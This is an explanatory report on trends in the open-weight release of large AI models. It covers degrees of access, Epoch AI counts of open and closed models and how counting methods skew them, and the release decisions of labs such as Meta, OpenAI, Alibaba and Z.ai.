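# Open release of large AI models: trends, outside access and risk assessment

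## What releasing a model means

Releasing an AI model means giving people outside the organisation that built it some way to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic run their leading models on computers they control, and customers send requests to them over the internet. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published the weights of large models, which are the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download a copy and run it without asking permission. Outsiders who have the weights can do things with the model that customers of a closed service cannot, and the developer loses most of its ability to intervene.

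### Weights, training and adaptation

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To make a prediction, software combines the input with billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start as random values. During training, the software predicts the next token in a passage, compares the prediction with the actual token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further, for instance on sample answers or on problems with checkable solutions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training.

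Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it used, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of more than 3,700 models, estimates this figure in two ways for Llama 2-70B, which Meta published in July 2023. The first uses the size of the model and its training data. Meta trained the model's 70 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens, and training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the total is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The second uses the hardware. Meta reported 1.72 million hours of work by graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation), each rated at 312 trillion operations a second. If they ran at 40% of that speed, the total is 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates agree closely, but the method needs a developer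 that reports its data or its hardware, and Epoch AI has a compute figure for only 38% of the models in its database. Epoch AI calls a model large-scale if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, whereas a frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given date.

Some models use only part of their weights to process each token. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token, because the model uses only 16 of its 896 blocks of weights ("experts") each time. The number of active weights largely determines how much arithmetic an answer requires. Running the model still requires enough memory for all 2.8 trillion, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

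Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does, for example to make it better at Swahili or tax law. Fine-tuning takes far less data and compute than building a model from scratch, and the result is called a derivative model. Toscano (2025), in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, examined about 20,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model files, and found that most build on an existing model. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals. This can happen by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data had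 this effect.

Distillation trains one model, usually a small one, on the outputs of another. It doesn't require the other model's weights, so closed models can also be distilled. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller versions, including one with 8 billion weights that runs on a personal computer.

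The same procedure works on data other than words. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each of twenty kinds of amino acid, and DNA as a string of four letters. A biological language model is trained to predict parts of these strings, as a text model predicts words. Enough models have been trained on biological data that Epoch AI keeps a separate dataset of them, described in *Biology AI Models Documentation*. The developers of these models face the same choice about release.

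### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, drawn from systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. (Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models.) In a fully closed system, nobody outside the developer can use any part, whether or not the public knows it exists. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and studies possible harms in between. Hosted access is through an app or website, where people can do little more than type prompts and read the replies. Access through an API, which lets software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers, allows outsiders to build products and run systematic tests, and some APIs also offer fine-tuning. A downloadable model comes with its weights, and a fully open one also comes with everything else, including the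 training data and code.

Separately from the level of access, a developer decides whether to vet the people who get it. Solaiman calls this gating. It works fairly well for a hosted model, since the developer can revoke an account, but less well for a downloadable one, because a researcher with the file can pass it to a colleague without leaving a trace.

Epoch AI sorts the models in its database on a similar scale that puts more emphasis on licences. The table compares the two scales.

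| What outsiders get | Level in Solaiman | Category in Epoch AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fully closed | Unreleased | DeepMind's Gopher |
| An app or website | Hosted | Hosted access (no API) | Midjourney, at its launch |
| An API | Cloud-based or API | API access | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Downloadable | Open weights (restricted use), or (non-commercial) | Meta's Llama 2-70B |
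| Weights under a permissive licence | Downloadable | Open weights (unrestricted) | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Weights, code and information about the data, under an open licence | Fully open | Open weights (unrestricted), with training code in a separate field | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |

Staged release has no row in the table because it describes a model moving from one row to another over time. OpenAI moved its image generator DALL·E 2 from hosted access to an API after seven months. Kimi K3 moved faster, with Moonshot AI unveiling it on 16 July 2026 and outside leaderboards carrying scores for it by 23 July. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) still listed the weights as due for release on 27 July.

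An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence and whether or not the developer publishes the data and code. A closed model's weights stay with the developer. "Open source" is a stricter term, though developers often use it for any model with public weights. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, published by the Open Source Initiative in October 2024, requires developers to release the weights, the software used to prepare the training data and train the model, and all the training data they can legally share. For data they cannot share, such as patient records, a detailed description is enough. The legal terms must leave everyone free to use, study, modify and share the model.

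Critics of that last provision want the definition to require the release of all training data, because outsiders cannot fully reproduce or check a model without it. The Open Source Initiative answers that this rule would limit open-source AI to models trained on freely shareable data, a tiny niche that would include little medical AI. The current definition protects people's freedom to modify a model and train a similar one, but does not guarantee that they can reproduce the original exactly.

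Few of the famous releases meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. In the Initiative's trial assessments, which it does not regard as certifications, OLMo, Pythia and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of their components, their legal terms or both. DeepSeek-R1 has a permissive licence, but *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and other SoTA* (Sapkota, Raza and Karkee, 2025) points out that DeepSeek withheld the training data and part of the code. Assessments of the most open models can also differ. Solaiman classed BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built in public, as fully open because all its components are available, but the Initiative thought it would probably pass only with a different licence. Moonshot AI calls Kimi K3 "open-weight" and does not claim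 that it is open source. Its licence requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement.

### Why "open" and "closed" are too coarse

Even a more detailed scale of release doesn't measure whether anyone can use what the developer has released. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability from access, and divide access into resourcing, technical usability and utility.

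Resourcing covers hardware and money. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, they fill 405 gigabytes, and running the model takes further memory on top. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 when Solaiman and colleagues did their sums. They put the minimum at eight of these chips, or $200,000 before servers, electricity and staff. At the original precision of two bytes per weight the model needs at least eleven. A user of the closed GPT-4 at that time paid OpenAI $10 per million tokens of input and $30 per million of output, with no hardware to buy. For a small university group GPT-4 was the more accessible of the two, even though it was closed. (The prices are rough, as the authors stress, and date from early 2025.)

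Technical usability covers interfaces, tools, skill and eligibility. Using a chat window takes no training, whereas setting up a model on one's own machines takes some knowledge of software and hardware. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk on the same scheme, Solaiman (2025) observes that a closed model with a simple interface can reach a mass public, including people with bad intentions. Her example is the man who consulted ChatGPT before the Cybertruck bombing of January 2025. Some features that people associate with openness do not distinguish open models from closed ones. Solaiman and colleagues compared two open-weight models (Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3) with two closed models (GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and found that all four permitted some form of fine-tuning and came with customised licence terms.

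Utility is how well a model's abilities suit the person who has it. Meta listed eight languages for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek listed dozens for v3, so an Amharic speaker had some use for v3 and little for Llama 3.1, though both were open-weight. Unlike the two closed models, the two open-weight models did not accept images.

The scheme is a checklist that doesn't assign relative importance to its variables. Most of them appear as both a benefit and a risk, since an easier interface helps everybody. The scheme therefore can't be used to determine which of two releases is more dangerous. It does show that publishing a model's weights is separate from the model's spread, which also depends on hardware, software and intermediaries. The intermediaries matter considerably. When Willison wrote about Kimi K3 on the day of its release, seven companies were already serving it through the marketplace OpenRouter,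 most of them at Moonshot AI's own price. Customers of those companies use an open-weight model in the same way that others use a closed one.

### What a developer cannot take back

Even with all these refinements, open and closed models differ in one way: a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can reverse the publication. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional".

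Every request to a closed model passes through machines that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can log requests, look for patterns of abuse, block an account, filter answers, or limit how much any one person can ask for. If it finds a flaw, it can swap in a corrected model for all users at once, and in the worst case it can switch the model off. A downloaded copy runs on hardware the developer has no access to, so a correction helps only those who choose to install it. Hugging Face or another host can delete its copy of the weights, which Solaiman and colleagues count as a way of reducing a model's reach, but the copies on other people's disks remain. If somebody fine-tunes the safeguards away, that version can circulate too, and later users can run it without the skill or money needed to make it.

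A developer can also lose control of a model without deciding to publish it. In 2022, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer hosted access first and the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Control over a closed model is also limited. Developers see requests but often not the purpose behind them, so they have only a narrow view of actual use, as Tse and colleagues concede. People can get around filters with carefully worded queries alone, and customers who fine-tune a closed model through an API can override its safeguards. Few people can run the largest open-weight models on their own because the hardware is so expensive. Those who rent access from a hosting company are again subject to oversight, but by the host rather than the developer. Tse and colleagues infer that misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly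 from well-resourced actors. That seems right for the full models, but it is less reassuring about the smaller ones that others distil from them.

The same facts are advantages for users. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines need not send patient data to anyone, and a ship or a remote clinic can use one without a connection. A closed provider may alter or retire a model that a business depends on or that a scientist needs to repeat an experiment, whereas downloaded weights will still give the same model in five years. A developer cannot offer users this permanence without giving up the ability to withdraw the model. Users can also fine-tune the model as they please, and researchers can examine the weights directly, which some work on the inner mechanisms of models requires.

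Most of the developer's own checks therefore have to come before publication. How strict they should be depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow.

Since 2019, developers have moved both towards and away from open release. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, but offered GPT-3 only through an API in 2020. The BigScience research community published BLOOM with all its components in 2022, and Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence in January 2025. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was then the largest open-weight language model available, according to Fortune (2026).

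## Counts of released models by year and country

Counting every model that meets a fixed rule is a fairer way to judge whether AI is becoming more open or more closed than picking out individual releases, which can support either view. A few organisations keep registries for this purpose. Most published figures on large models come from Epoch AI's registry, so they depend heavily on how Epoch AI finds and classifies models.

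### Epoch AI's count of April 2024

In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) looked for every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-3. A training run of that size cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at December 2023 cloud prices.

The researchers first searched sites where developers share and compare models. On Papers With Code, which collected machine-learning papers and test results, they examined the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 entries and every model with at least a billion weights. They searched Hugging Face for models of that size with more than 100 downloads, and checked leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. To find models that English-language sites had missed, they ran keyword searches in 15 other languages and looked at the top 100 results for each keyword. Searches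 on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, found many models they had not known about. They estimated training compute where developers had not reported it.

The search found 81 models. Of these, 69 were language models, 5 combined language with images, and 7 were not trained on text. Companies built 71 of them. Of the 81, 43 came from American organisations, 19 from Chinese organisations, 6 from the United Kingdom (all from DeepMind), 10 from other countries, and 3 from international collaborations.

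Outsiders could download the weights of 38 of the 81 models (47%). The first open model above the threshold was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, and Meta had published a dozen by April 2024. Chinese developers released the weights of 12 of their 19 models (63%), compared with 26 of 62 (42%) for all other developers. Most of the open models were small by the standards of the list. About 86% used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and only five used more. The largest, Falcon-180B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4.

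### Later figures by year and country

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP has grown quickly. The October 2024 version of *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) includes 127 confirmed models and 94 that probably passed this threshold. *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024) counts 84 open models with known compute, most of them between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. By autumn 2026, Epoch AI had marked 521 models as certainly or possibly above the threshold, three times the 167 confirmed and unconfirmed models that Rahman and colleagues had found.

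In the autumn 2026 copy of its full database, Epoch AI records a country for 98% of models, a form of access for 77% and a compute figure for 38%. Estimates of the share of models that are open can therefore use most of the database when broken down by year or country, but only a minority of models when limited to one range of compute.

*70 Years of AI*, a student project by Malik, examines the trend by year using a copy of the database from early 2026. Malik found that the open share of new models rose sharply in 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 and the models of the French company Mistral prompted many adaptations. The share fell to 43% in 2024 and partly recovered to 51% in 2025. These figures cover AI models of every size, including 944 from 2024 alone, and the median training cost, where known, was about $27,000. They also depend on how one counts models with no recorded form of access, which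 make up nearly a quarter of the current database. In Malik's statistical model, development by a company was the strongest predictor of closed weights, and frontier models were less likely than others to be open.

Releases from the same year look less open in a narrower count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses only the models that Epoch AI labels notable, for instance because they set a record on a benchmark, gathered over 1,000 citations or had more than a million monthly users. The copy of the data from 12 February 2026 includes 95 such models from 2025. Outsiders could reach 45 of them only through an API, and some of the other 50 only through an app or not at all, so the open share was below 53%. Stanford HAI describes a continuing shift towards controlled access, with API-only releases rising since 2020. The developers of 80 of the 95 models released no training code.

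The United States produced 50 of the notable models of 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5. These totals don't show what share of each country's models was open, and the April 2024 split is too old to use instead because it predates the large Chinese releases of 2025 and 2026. More recent evidence covers the largest open models, not the open share of all models. The software analyst firm RedMonk wrote in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (September 2026) that nearly all of the year's largest and best open-weight models were Chinese, and named Inkling from Thinking Machines and Nvidia's Nemotron as exceptions. theCUBE Research, another analyst firm, cites an analysis of the first seven months of 2026. The largest Chinese open release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, while the largest American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of the seven months.

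### The largest training runs

Open release is rarer among models with the largest training runs. As of February 2025, the 16 largest runs in Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* had each used at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Only three of them produced open-weight models: Llama 3.1-405B, Mistral Large 2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Of these, Epoch AI classed only Nemotron as unrestricted. Three of the 16 models were Chinese, two from Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) and one from ByteDance, and all three were closed, although Chinese developers often release their models openly.

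The ratio between the largest closed run and the largest open one has swung widely. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for each date.

| Date | Largest open-weight run (FLOP) | Largest closed run (FLOP) | Closed ÷ open |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Falcon-180B, 3.8 × 10^24 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 |
| February 2025 | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | 12 |
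| September 2026 | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25, unless a newer release is larger | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 13 or less |

Meta nearly closed the gap with a single release, but xAI reopened it seven months later with Grok-3. The figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, which describes it as the largest *known* training run, so an undisclosed run could have been much larger.

The estimates for closed models are also much rougher. Meta reported the compute for Llama 3.1-405B, and anyone can check it from the model's 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion training tokens. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Epoch AI combined benchmark scores with guesses about the hardware and labelled the result speculative. Its "confident" figures should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones only within a factor of 30. The 13-fold gap of April 2024 could therefore have been far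 larger, or might not have existed. Even for GPT-4, which analysts have studied closely, the 90% range runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or between 2 and 12 times the compute for Falcon-180B.

It is unclear whether any open release of 2026 has overtaken Llama 3.1-405B in training compute. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many weights, but only 104 billion of them are active for each token, so training on each token takes about a quarter as much computation. To match Llama's training compute, Moonshot AI would have had to train Kimi K3 on about 61 trillion tokens, four times as many as Meta used, ignoring any further training after the main run. A chart of open releases by number of weights can therefore show a steep rise while training compute rises slowly or not at all.

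### How the choice of models changes the share

RedMonk counts 51% of 96 models, or about 49, as "open in some fashion". This matches Malik's figure for 2025, but the two measure different things. RedMonk does not publish its list or a rule for inclusion, so nobody outside the firm can check how far the list favours well-known products. It sets no compute threshold, so a closed model counts towards the total even if its developer reveals nothing about its training. "Open in some fashion" is also a loose test. Alibaba released a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence and the 2.4-trillion-weight version under a commercially restrictive one, and both could count as open on RedMonk's terms.

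The table sets the main counts side by side, with the feature of each that does most to distort its open share.

| Models counted | Open share | Date of data | Main source of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, confirmed compute (Rahman and colleagues) | 47% | April 2024 | Leaves out closed models with undisclosed compute |
| 16 largest runs (*Compute-intensive models*) | 19% | February 2025 | Several entries per company; rough estimates for closed models |
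| All sizes, published in 2025 (Malik) | 51% | Early 2026 | Mixes small research models with commercial ones |
| Notable, published in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | Below 53% | February 2026 | Favours models with many users or citations |
| Tracked models (RedMonk) | 51% | September 2026 | No published list or rule |

Undisclosed compute is probably the biggest problem with the count of large-scale models. Anyone can count the weights in an open model's published file, so the only number that might be missing from a compute estimate is the number of training tokens. The developer of a closed model can withhold both the number of weights and the number of tokens. Open models are therefore easier to add to the confirmed list than closed models of the same size.

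In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models confirmed to exceed 10^23 FLOP and another 86 whose compute was unknown but might exceed it, including Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora. The open share of all 167 depends heavily on how many of the 86 were open.

| Open models among the 86 | Open models in total | Open share of 167 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 23% |
| 22 (about a quarter) | 60 | 36% |
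| 40 | 78 | 47% |
| All 86 | 124 | 74% |

The open share stays at 47% only if 40 of the 86 unconfirmed models were open. That seems too many, because the unconfirmed list contains more image, video and robotics models than the confirmed one, and commercial developers in these fields rarely publish details. At least some were open, though, since Alibaba, which has released many open models, also ranks higher once the unconfirmed models are included. A share between 25% and 40% seems more plausible than the published 47%, though some of the 86 may not have reached the threshold.

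Epoch AI has since filled many of the gaps by inferring compute from benchmark scores, as it did for 6 of the 13 closed models among the 16 largest runs. This keeps closed models in the count but makes their position uncertain. For example, GPT-4o ranks immediately above Llama 3.1-405B, with 3.81 × 10^25 FLOP against 3.8 × 10^25, but the GPT-4o estimate could be wrong by a factor of 30.

A fixed threshold also becomes easier to pass over time. In 2020 few models exceeded 10^23 FLOP (Rahman and colleagues give both 2 and 11 for that year, and Epoch AI's later page has 5), and all of them were near the limit of what anyone could train. Grok 4 used about 5,000 times the threshold. Many of the models that now pass it are middling in size, and their developers have less to lose by publishing them. The open share of large-scale models could therefore keep rising even if no leading company released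 weights again. Epoch AI's separate label for frontier models avoids this problem by including only models that ranked in the top five by training compute when released, and it applies to 138 models so far. But nobody can rank a model whose compute is unknown, so non-disclosure affects this label even more.

The search methods favour some developers over others. A search of Hugging Face mostly finds open models, while leaderboards and news searches find companies that want attention. Rahman and colleagues note that security firms such as Darktrace rarely describe the models inside their products, and that it is often hard to tell whether a company's chatbot runs on its own model or on OpenAI's. They also could not know how many models laboratories had trained but never announced. If one instead counted everything that developers upload, almost every model in the world would be open. Hugging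 Face hosts more than two million models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Most of them are small or adapted from other models.

Counts also depend on whether a family of models is counted once or many times. The 16 largest training runs come from only nine developers, with three models each from OpenAI and Anthropic and two each from Google, xAI and Zhipu AI. Three of the nine developers had an open model on the list, so counting developers instead of models raises the open share from 19% to 33%. Stanford HAI's count for 2025 includes 19 notable models from OpenAI. Open families can grow even faster because outsiders add to them. Malik found 55 models in Epoch AI's database that derive from Llama 2. A registry that lists every adaptation therefore makes a single decision by Meta look like dozens of open releases.

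Counting by country raises a similar problem because many models have developers in more than one country. Rahman and colleagues put these models in a separate multinational group. *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (Our World in Data, 2025), which covers 20 countries and territories, counts a model with authors in two countries fully for both. Poleg, a writer who charts the training compute of Epoch AI's notable models, divides each multinational model equally between its countries. The choice matters for Britain because of DeepMind. Rahman and colleagues counted DeepMind's models as British until it merged with Google Brain in April 2023, and as multinational after that. *Compute-intensive models* lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, so each could add a whole model, half a model or nothing to Britain's total, depending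 on the counting method.

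## What individual labs have released and withheld

OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba have each published the weights of some large models and withheld others, and each has changed its approach more than once. The table lists the releases that best show these changes. Where a row gives two sizes, the one in brackets is the number of active parameters.

| Lab (country) | Model | Date | Size | What the lab published |
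|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-2 | Feb–Nov 2019 | 1.5 billion | Weights, in four stages |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-3 | June 2020 | 175 billion | API only |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 117 billion (5.1 billion) | Weights |
| Meta (US) | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | Weights |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark | Apr 2026 | – | App, then a limited API |
| Meta (US) | Muse Glimmer | Aug 2026 | 30 billion | Weights |
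| Meta (US) | Muse Wonder | 12 Oct 2026 | – | No weights |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open | 15 Oct 2026 | 816 billion (42 billion) | Weights |
| DeepSeek (China) | R1 | Jan 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | Weights |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Weights |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Weights |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8-Max | By Aug 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Weights |
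| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | Nov 2026 | – | API only |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | Aug 2026 | 753 billion (40 billion) | Weights, about two weeks after launch |
| Mistral (France) | Large 4 | Oct 2026 | About 1 trillion | No weights as of 17 Oct |
| Reflection (US) | Beam | Oct 2026 | – | No weights as of 17 Oct |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340 billion | Weights |

### OpenAI

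OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model in stages and watched for misuse. When it published the largest version in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI gave different reasons for withholding GPT-3. When it launched the API in June 2020, it said that selling access would pay for its research, that few outsiders could run such a large model, and that it could respond to abuse more easily if the model stayed on its own machines. OpenAI continued to publish some weights, releasing the speech-recognition model Whisper for anyone to download in September 2022 while still selling access to its language models.

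After releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI did not release another open-weight language model for nearly six years. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but that a new strategy was not its highest priority. OpenAI announced an open-weight model that spring and postponed it twice. Altman said the second delay, in July, was to run more safety tests, because nobody can pull weights back once they are out. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, after testing how dangerous a deliberately fine-tuned version could become. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which it kept closed. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b performed about as well as o4-mini, a small reasoning model the company had sold since April.

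### Meta

Meta gave the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within days. It released Llama 2 for commercial use that July and Llama 3.1-405B, then its largest model, a year later. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it never released. Developers responded badly to Llama 4, and Business Standard traces Meta's change of strategy to that response.

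On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its superintelligence team. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described it as a closed model and a shift from the company's earlier approach. But Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported the same day that Meta planned to release a version under an open-source licence.

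That version took six months. On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that, according to Hugging Face (2026), it had distilled from Muse. It also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, "in coming weeks" (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). By 2 September Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3, and *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would not say whether it would open that one. On 12 October Meta announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it claimed rivalled the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Three days later it released Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The name of an image file on Meta's page refers to version 1.2, so this appears to be the model promised in August.

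In August, Meta promised to release the weights of what was then its best model. It did so 66 days later, but by then it had at least three newer models that it was withholding. Muse Spark Open was still a large step for American open releases. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who follows open models in his newsletter Interconnects, judged it the strongest American open model by a wide margin.

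### DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba

Of the large Chinese developers, DeepSeek has released model weights most consistently. It published the weights of V3 in December 2024 and of R1 a month later, and Business Standard lists its V4-Flash among the leading open-weight models of 2026. Moonshot AI adopted open release later. It kept its reasoning model k1.5 closed in January 2025, then published the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July. It has since published the weights of Kimi K3, as it had promised.

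Alibaba has long published the weights of some Qwen models and withheld those of others. The dozens it has published range from versions small enough for a phone to a coding model with 480 billion weights, but it offered Qwen2.5-Max (January 2025) and Qwen3-Max (September 2025), its largest models at the time, only as a service. It then published the weights of the full version of Qwen3.8-Max. Its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, followed months later, on 16 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup compiled from the vendors' own pages, lists it as available only through an API. The release of Qwen3.8-Max therefore did not begin a practice of publishing every flagship at launch, though Alibaba could still publish Qwen4-Max's weights later, as Moonshot AI and Z.ai did with their flagships.

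### Z.ai and the GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it wanted to test and strengthen its controls first because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments. Ordinary customers could pay for the model through a subscription or the API, at prices listed in DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

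The weights did come out. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face offers them for download, and ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* puts their publication about two weeks after the launch, as promised. The card also supports the stated reason for the wait, because it tells users that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, against 77.2% for GLM-5.2. The jump was much bigger on tests of turning a flaw into a working attack. The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and on ExploitGym the new model solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours where the old one had solved 29. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol remained well ahead on both. (Z.ai ran these tests itself.)

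Two weeks may not be enough to make the model much safer. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service, and fine-tuning can undo the refusal training. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modify or use the model.

A delay can also give software makers time to fix security flaws before the weights are released, which leaves attackers fewer to use. Z.ai claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel. But security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw, and the delay was only two weeks. GLM-5.3 also has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and all of its gains come from further training, so a well-funded group could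 have attempted similar training on its own.

A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) said that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. OpenAI had also cited safety when it postponed gpt-oss a year earlier.

The episode can't establish that safety was the reason the weights came later than the service. Moonshot AI had planned an eleven-day gap for Kimi K3 and, if the Concordia researcher is right, made no public safety case for it. During such a gap the developer is the only seller of its model, which benefits any company with an API. The licence for GLM-5.3 is similarly ambiguous. It requires some large hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.ai, and the requirement depends on their revenue, so it applies to the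 firms best placed to undercut Z.ai as well as to those best placed to spread the model. The capability behind the delay was real by Z.ai's own measurements, but waiting two weeks would have made commercial sense even without it.

### Mistral, Reflection and Nvidia

Mistral's policy has varied about as much as Meta's. The French company became known in 2023 for freely downloadable models, but it released its first Mistral Large as a closed product in February 2024 and published the weights of Large 2 that July for research use only. Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) was closed, but Large 3, with 675 billion weights, was released under a fully permissive licence that December.

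Mistral had announced Large 4 and its scores but had not yet released the weights, Lambert wrote on 17 October 2026. The same was true of Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection. TechCentral.ie, however, wrote that month that Mistral had "released" the trillion-parameter Large 4 as a challenge to Chinese dominance of open weights. According to Lambert, Meta published the weights of a stronger model before either company released its own. Until their weights are available, Large 4 and Beam belong in the category that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses in its charts for weights that a developer has promised but not released.

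Nvidia published Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024 and has continued the series since. In early December 2026, Nvidia was planning to expand the Nemotron family and Amazon unveiled its first open-weight model, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, which relays a CNBC report.

### The reasons labs give for publishing

Mark Zuckerberg has argued for open release at more length than any other head of a large lab. In July 2024 he argued mainly from Meta's own interest. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes him as saying that Meta must avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem", in which a rival could restrict what Meta builds. He added that Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not rely on selling access to models for its income, so it lost little by giving them away. Fortune (2025) reported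 that by July 2025 he was writing about the risks of superintelligence and warning that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open.

In his essay of 10 August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues for distributing power and presents open models as one way to do it. He rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an "extreme concentration of power" can make it safe. He also writes that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and that the United States will have to loosen its rules, including those on distillation, if it wants its open models to lead. He does not think restricting access to foreign open models would work.

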